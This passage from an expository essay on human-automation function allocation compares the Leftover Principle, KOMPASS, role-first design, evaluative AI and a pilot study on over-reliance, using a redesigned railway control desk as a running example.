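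This arrangement gives the controller regular work but no practice with serious disruptions, because the software handles all of them. If the planners reversed it, the controller would take over in the middle of a disruption without having followed the traffic beforehand. The planners might do better to keep the controller in charge of the busiest junction at all times and let the software take over only the others.

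### Complementarity and the KOMPASS criteria

Complementarity is harder to apply, because "support each other" gives no criteria for judging a design. KOMPASS, a Swiss method, is an attempt to supply them. Grote and colleagues start from the familiar view that people are good at ill-defined problems and machines at well-defined ones. They add that people can use this strength only if they have the necessary skills and motivation, so the job has to provide for both. Under the Leftover Principle, people also get the ill-defined problems, but nobody checks whether the rest of their work prepares them.

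The method belongs to sociotechnical design, a tradition that began in the 1950s with studies of British coal mines. Miners had organized their own work in small groups. Each miner had several skills, and the group's pay depended on the total coal three shifts produced from their part of the seam. When the mines introduced new technology, managers replaced these groups with larger, specialized shifts and paid each shift for its own task. Productivity fell, and the researchers concluded that when something went wrong in one task, the workers no longer had the skills or motivation to coordinate with those whose tasks it affected. The machinery didn't require managers to divide the jobs in exactly this way.

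Designers who use KOMPASS apply criteria at three levels. The table lists some of them, with questions that the railway's planners might ask.

| Level | Some of the criteria | Question about the railway desk |
|---|---|---|
| Person and machine | Transparent processes, authority to decide, flexibility | Can the controller see why the software is holding a train, and release it? |
| The person's task | Completeness, planning and decisions, variety, chances to learn | Does the controller plan the traffic or only handle exceptions? |
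| The work system | Staff with several skills, autonomous groups, means of dealing with disturbances where they begin | Can the people at the desk deal with a delay themselves, or do they have to wait for a manager? |

The original railway desk does especially badly on the second level. But the criteria have no weights, and they don't settle what planners should do when improving the job makes the trains later. Grote and colleagues want a team that includes the people affected to work out the design together. They also acknowledge that their method helps designers balance the parts of one task but gives them too little help with the connections between tasks.

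Černetič and Blatnik, in *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing*, used an extended version of KOMPASS to evaluate a computer system that helped a maker of electricity meters get components delivered just in time. Their study is evidence that people can apply the criteria in a real company, but finding out whether the criteria lead to better work would require comparing a workplace designed with them to one designed without them.

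### Five requirements for any division

Feigh and Pritchett take a different approach. They don't look for the best division of work but set out five requirements that any division should meet, whichever rule the designer used:

| Requirement | How the original railway desk does |
|---|---|
| Each person and machine can perform each of their functions | The planners tested only the software |
| Each can perform all of their functions together, in realistic conditions | Nobody tested whether a controller can stay alert for a quiet shift and then handle an accident |
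| The coordination that the division creates is manageable | The planners left supervision and data entry off the list |
| The division suits the way the work unfolds over time | An accident requires knowledge of the traffic, but the software now handles the traffic |
| Designers chose the division deliberately, early in the design | It followed from a threshold of 95% |

A designer who follows the Leftover Principle checks only half of the first requirement, and may not check that half properly. Feigh and Pritchett observe that engineers often call a machine capable of a function if it can perform it in expected conditions. When managers give a function to a person, they also expect that person to take responsibility for the result and to keep trying in unfamiliar conditions.

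The second requirement is useful because a workload can be manageable on average but impossible at its peak. Automation usually lowers the average, but it can also create peaks. If an air traffic controller suddenly changes an aircraft's route, the pilots may have to reprogram the automation, find new charts and answer the controller all at once. Fire stations keep enough staff for emergencies, even though an average hour requires fewer people, and Feigh and Pritchett think designers of other teams may have to plan the same way. They also want each person's functions to form a coherent role, in which the same information serves several tasks, as it did when the railway controller both set the order of the trains and closed the track.

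These requirements come from a literature review, not an experiment, and they don't tell designers how to find a division that meets them. Feigh and Pritchett say that many problems appear only in simulation or actual operation. Similarly, the workshop described in Beevis and Essens's *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation* (1997) had recommended testing each division as early as possible, with computer simulations or prototypes. A NATO study group had found function allocation to be the weakest class of technique that human factors specialists were using, and the workshop's participants heard of no new techniques for it.

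### Designing the role before the interface

The most detailed recent procedure comes from Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*. They argue that a good interface can't rescue a role that people are unable to perform, so designers should settle the role first. A team of people who know the work, human factors specialists and AI experts goes through these steps:

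1. Analyse the work as people actually do it, through observation and interviews. For each subtask, record its purpose, what the person does, what knowledge this takes and how people acquire that knowledge.
2. Propose AI functions for each subtask. List functions that would support the person separately from those that would replace the person, so that the team doesn't consider only automation.
3. Describe what the person would do if the company introduced each function, and rate the resulting role.
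4. Change the AI functions and rate the role again, until it is acceptable.
5. Design the interface, starting with a storyboard that shows how the person and the AI would work together on each subtask.

Zinsli and colleagues provide rating scales for knowledge and learning. Designers can add other criteria, such as those in KOMPASS.

| Criterion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The person rarely uses it | The person uses it now and then | The person uses it continuously |
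| Learning | The person gains little direct experience | The person gains experience and forms ideas, but rarely tests them | The person gains experience, reflects on it and tests improvements |

Their example is a fictional company that plans heating and ventilation systems. Preparing a quotation takes a long time, and staff can't use past projects because there are too many to read. The team first considers having AI analyse the project data and work out what each building needs. But staff would then lose the knowledge they need to check the AI's results, and would no longer learn what they need to plan the systems. In the final storyboard, staff analyse the data and propose possible heating systems without AI. AI then lists the advantages and disadvantages of each system.

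This design protects the staff's knowledge, but it doesn't seem to solve the company's problem. There are still too many past projects to read, and the AI no longer helps with them. A search tool that found the five most similar projects might have helped without taking over the analysis. The method would allow such a tool, since designers can propose supporting functions for every subtask. But a team couldn't tell from the two rating scales that it had given up too much, because both measure what the work does for the person rather than how well or how quickly it gets done.

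### The railway desk, designed again

The railway's planners could use this method on their own desk. They begin by watching controllers who still order the trains themselves, and notice how much the rest of the job depends on that work. The planners then rate three designs for the function that made the biggest difference to the job, deciding which train goes first after a delay:

| What the software does | What the controller does | Knowledge | Learning |
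|---|---|---|---|
| Decides the order | Watches | Low | Low |
| Recommends an order | Approves about 40 recommendations a shift | Medium at best | Low |
| Lists the trains in conflict and gives evidence about the controller's proposed order | Makes about 40 decisions a shift | High | High, if the controller finds out how each decision turned out |

They choose the third design and then go through the other functions:

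| Function | Under the Leftover Principle | In the new design |
|---|---|---|
| Detect delays | Software | Software |
| Keep trains off occupied track | Software | Software |
| Set routes through junctions | Software | Software, following the controller's order of trains |
| Decide which train goes first | Software | Controller, with evidence from the software |
| Tell drivers and stations about changes | Software | Software |
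| Close track and reopen it | Controller | Controller, with a list of affected trains from the software |
| Handle an accident | Controller | Controller, with a live map and regular exercises that the software generates |
| Answer for the desk's decisions | Controller | Controller, who now makes the most important ones |

Only one function moves from the machine to the person, and most of the automation stays. Two of the software's new functions support work that the controller already had. Under the Leftover Principle, the planners had no reason to think of these two functions, because once a task failed the test for automation, they assigned it to the controller and didn't consider it further.

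Dettling and colleagues suggest building the supporting software from many small programs, called primitives, instead of one large AI system. People should be able to understand each program's purpose and workings easily. The controller sets priorities and decides which programs to use. To find suitable programs, designers break the work down into a hierarchy of tasks and start with the smallest. They rate each task on whether its purpose is clear, whether people can follow how it gets its result, and whether it is a sensible size. Size matters because a controller with 50 tiny programs could spend too long choosing between them during a disruption. If a task fails, designers try the larger one that contains it. The list of affected trains in the new design passes easily.

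### Evidence without a recommendation

The new design depends on software that helps a person decide without telling them what to do. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this evaluative AI. The software may rule out unlikely options or suggest some worth considering. The person then chooses a hypothesis to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it.

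In the power station's control room, an operator might suspect that a faulty pump has set off an alarm. The software could use a measure called the weight of evidence to show how much each reading supports that idea:

> weight = log₂ (how often the reading occurs with a pump fault ÷ how often it occurs without one)

Suppose strong vibration occurs in 60% of alarms with a pump fault and 15% of the others. Its weight is log₂ 4, or +2. A normal temperature occurs in 10% of alarms with a pump fault and 20% of the others, so its weight is −1. If the two readings are independent, the total is +1, so together they double the odds of a pump fault. The operator can see which readings support a pump fault and which count against it, and can then ask for the same list for the valve. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that combines this measure with image analysis to show evidence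 for and against different diagnoses of skin cancer.

Experiments so far have had mixed results on whether this helps. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people classified houses as low, medium or high in price from six features. Those who got evidence made better decisions than those who got recommendations, took about as long and were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) used a harder task and higher pay. People read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that the individual earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Some worked alone, and others got a recommendation, evidence, or both. One group could click two buttons to see the evidence for and against, the setup closest to Miller's proposal. This group didn't make significantly better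 decisions. People looked at the evidence only superficially, which suggests that someone in a hurry can skim evidence as easily as an explanation.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) may show one reason why average scores miss part of the effect. Its 290 participants did equally well with recommendations and with evidence, but those who got recommendations needed less evidence before deciding, which changed the kinds of errors they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Suppose two inspectors each make 15 mistakes in 100 checks. One rejects ten sound parts and passes five cracked ones, while the other rejects five sound parts and passes ten cracked ones. Their scores are the same, but an airline would much rather employ the first. Miller proposed evaluative AI, so it would be good for an independent team to replicate this result.

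Evidence can also become an implicit recommendation. If the software shows totals of +1 for the pump and −3 for the valve, the operator has little reason to read the rest. Designers could hide the totals, but then the operator would have to add up the readings under time pressure.

### The Supportive AI Framework

Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger (2025), in *The supportive AI framework*, go further and want AI to support learning, trust and motivation as well as decisions. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, compare an AI system that only recommends solutions to a teacher who tells students the answers to maths problems. They describe four kinds of support in the framework, and the railway could use all of them:

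| Kind of support | What the software might do at the railway desk |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show which junctions are filling up and how one delay is causing others |
| Exploration | Let the controller try two orders of trains in a simulation |
| Animation, or prompting people to think | Ask which signs led the controller to expect a delay |
| Mirroring | Show that the controller usually underestimates delays in snow |

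Hamouche and colleagues match such functions to the stages of learning from experience. A controller has an experience, reflects on it, draws a general rule from it and tries the rule out. The software could replay last night's disruption, help the controller write a rule about snow, and provide a simulation to test it in.

Some of these functions would work much better in a quiet hour than during a disruption, when a controller won't want to answer questions about their reasoning. Mirroring also requires the railway to record how each controller behaves and, in some versions, where they look. Staff may reasonably worry that managers will use the records to judge them, and controllers who fear this may stop trying anything unusual. The framework is still a set of ideas, although its authors plan to evaluate it.

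### Thirty-two pilots

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, ran one of the few experiments that compare these approaches with experts in a realistic task. They asked 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator to decide where to land when they couldn't reach their destination. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with runway, weather and fuel information. The researchers divided them into four groups of eight:

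- One group had only the table.
- One got recommendations of up to three airports once an emergency began.
- One got continuous support. During normal flight, the system highlighted possible problems at nearby airports in yellow or red, and it adjusted the highlights in an emergency. It never recommended an airport.
- One got continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

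Each pilot dealt with an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport. The researchers designed the closure to catch pilots who relied too much on the system. The system favoured Hanover, which is close to Hamburg, but many other aircraft would be heading there too, and the system didn't take traffic into account. The researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table. They counted any pilot who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic as relying too much on the system.

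| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure, compared with the table alone |
|---|---|---|
| Table alone | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that recommendations on their own made pilots less likely to think beyond the limits of the system. The difference between six pilots and one was statistically significant. The difference between six and four could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that continuous support is safer than recommendations. The pilots without AI did best in this scenario.

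Continuous support also influenced pilots in a way its designers hadn't intended, even though it never recommended anything. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, which was a better choice than Hanover. Pilots said the wet runways weren't a problem, but some found the red hard to ignore.

Some results favoured recommendations. The pilots who had both kinds of support saved the most time after the engine failure. In the medical emergency, they decided 82 seconds faster than those who had only recommendations, although this result was significant only by a looser standard. Many had already picked Casablanca as the place to go if something urgent happened, so they took the system's recommendation of it as confirmation. A recommendation seems to help more when someone has already formed an opinion. One pilot compared this to good cockpit practice, where a captain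 who wants an honest view lets the first officer speak first.

Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty of the 32 said having so much information in one place was the most useful thing. Even the version without AI provided that, so a designer who asked these pilots what they needed might have started with a good table.

The benefits of preparation were also easily lost. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine failure, and by then the aircraft had moved and they had to reassess the airports. Most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but Hamburg's closure didn't require one. Each pilot worked alone, although airliners have two, and the groups of eight were small. The system was a hand-written scoring formula, not a trained model, so its mistakes may have been easier to understand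 than those of current AI.

### What the alternatives cost

The Leftover Principle deserves criticism because its users don't check whether people can do the remaining work, but supporters of the alternatives haven't checked much more. The heating company is fictional, and both the Supportive AI Framework and the small programs that Dettling and colleagues propose are untested. Toni Wäfler co-wrote all of these papers as well as the 2002 paper on KOMPASS, so they represent a single line of research. De Winter and Dodou similarly complained in 2011 that researchers had tested many newer models of function allocation only in laboratories.

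A better job may also cost more. In the new railway design, a controller might spend five minutes on each decision instead of four, because reading the evidence takes time. Forty decisions and two track closures then fill four hours of the shift. The railway already pays for those hours, so wages at a single desk don't rise. But under the Leftover Principle each desk has only 40 minutes of routine work, and the railway might try to assign one controller to four desks. With the new design, those desks would need four controllers. The railway would also have to pay for the observation, the workshops and the supporting software.

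The railway may also have to accept worse decisions. If controllers are right 94% of the time and the software 96%, controllers make 2.4 bad decisions a shift and the software makes 1.6. With three shifts a day, that is 876 more bad decisions a year. If the software improves to 99% and the controllers stay at 94%, the difference grows to 2,190. The railway's signalling prevents collisions in either case, so giving controllers a better job means more delays for passengers, but a similar choice in a hospital might mean missed cancers.

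Evidence from the software might close the gap, but the railway shouldn't assume it will. When AI is better than people, adding a person has tended to make decisions worse. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a study in which people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. Experts working with AI didn't outperform both the AI and experts working alone, and they sometimes rejected correct suggestions. The result may not apply to the new desk, because those experts got suggestions rather than evidence for and against their own ideas.

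As a compromise, the controller could order the trains at one junction that accounts for a quarter of the decisions. With the better software, this would cause about 550 extra bad decisions a year instead of 2,190, and the controller would still make ten real decisions a shift. Nobody knows whether ten would be enough to maintain the skill, and the Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason for doubt.

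The railway could learn a lot from a six-month trial with the new design at some desks and the old one at others. It would compare delays, bad decisions, staff turnover and how long controllers take to describe the traffic when the screens go dark. Real accidents are too rare for the trial to compare how well controllers handle them, so the railway would have to stage accidents in a simulator, with controllers who come straight from a normal shift at each kind of desk.
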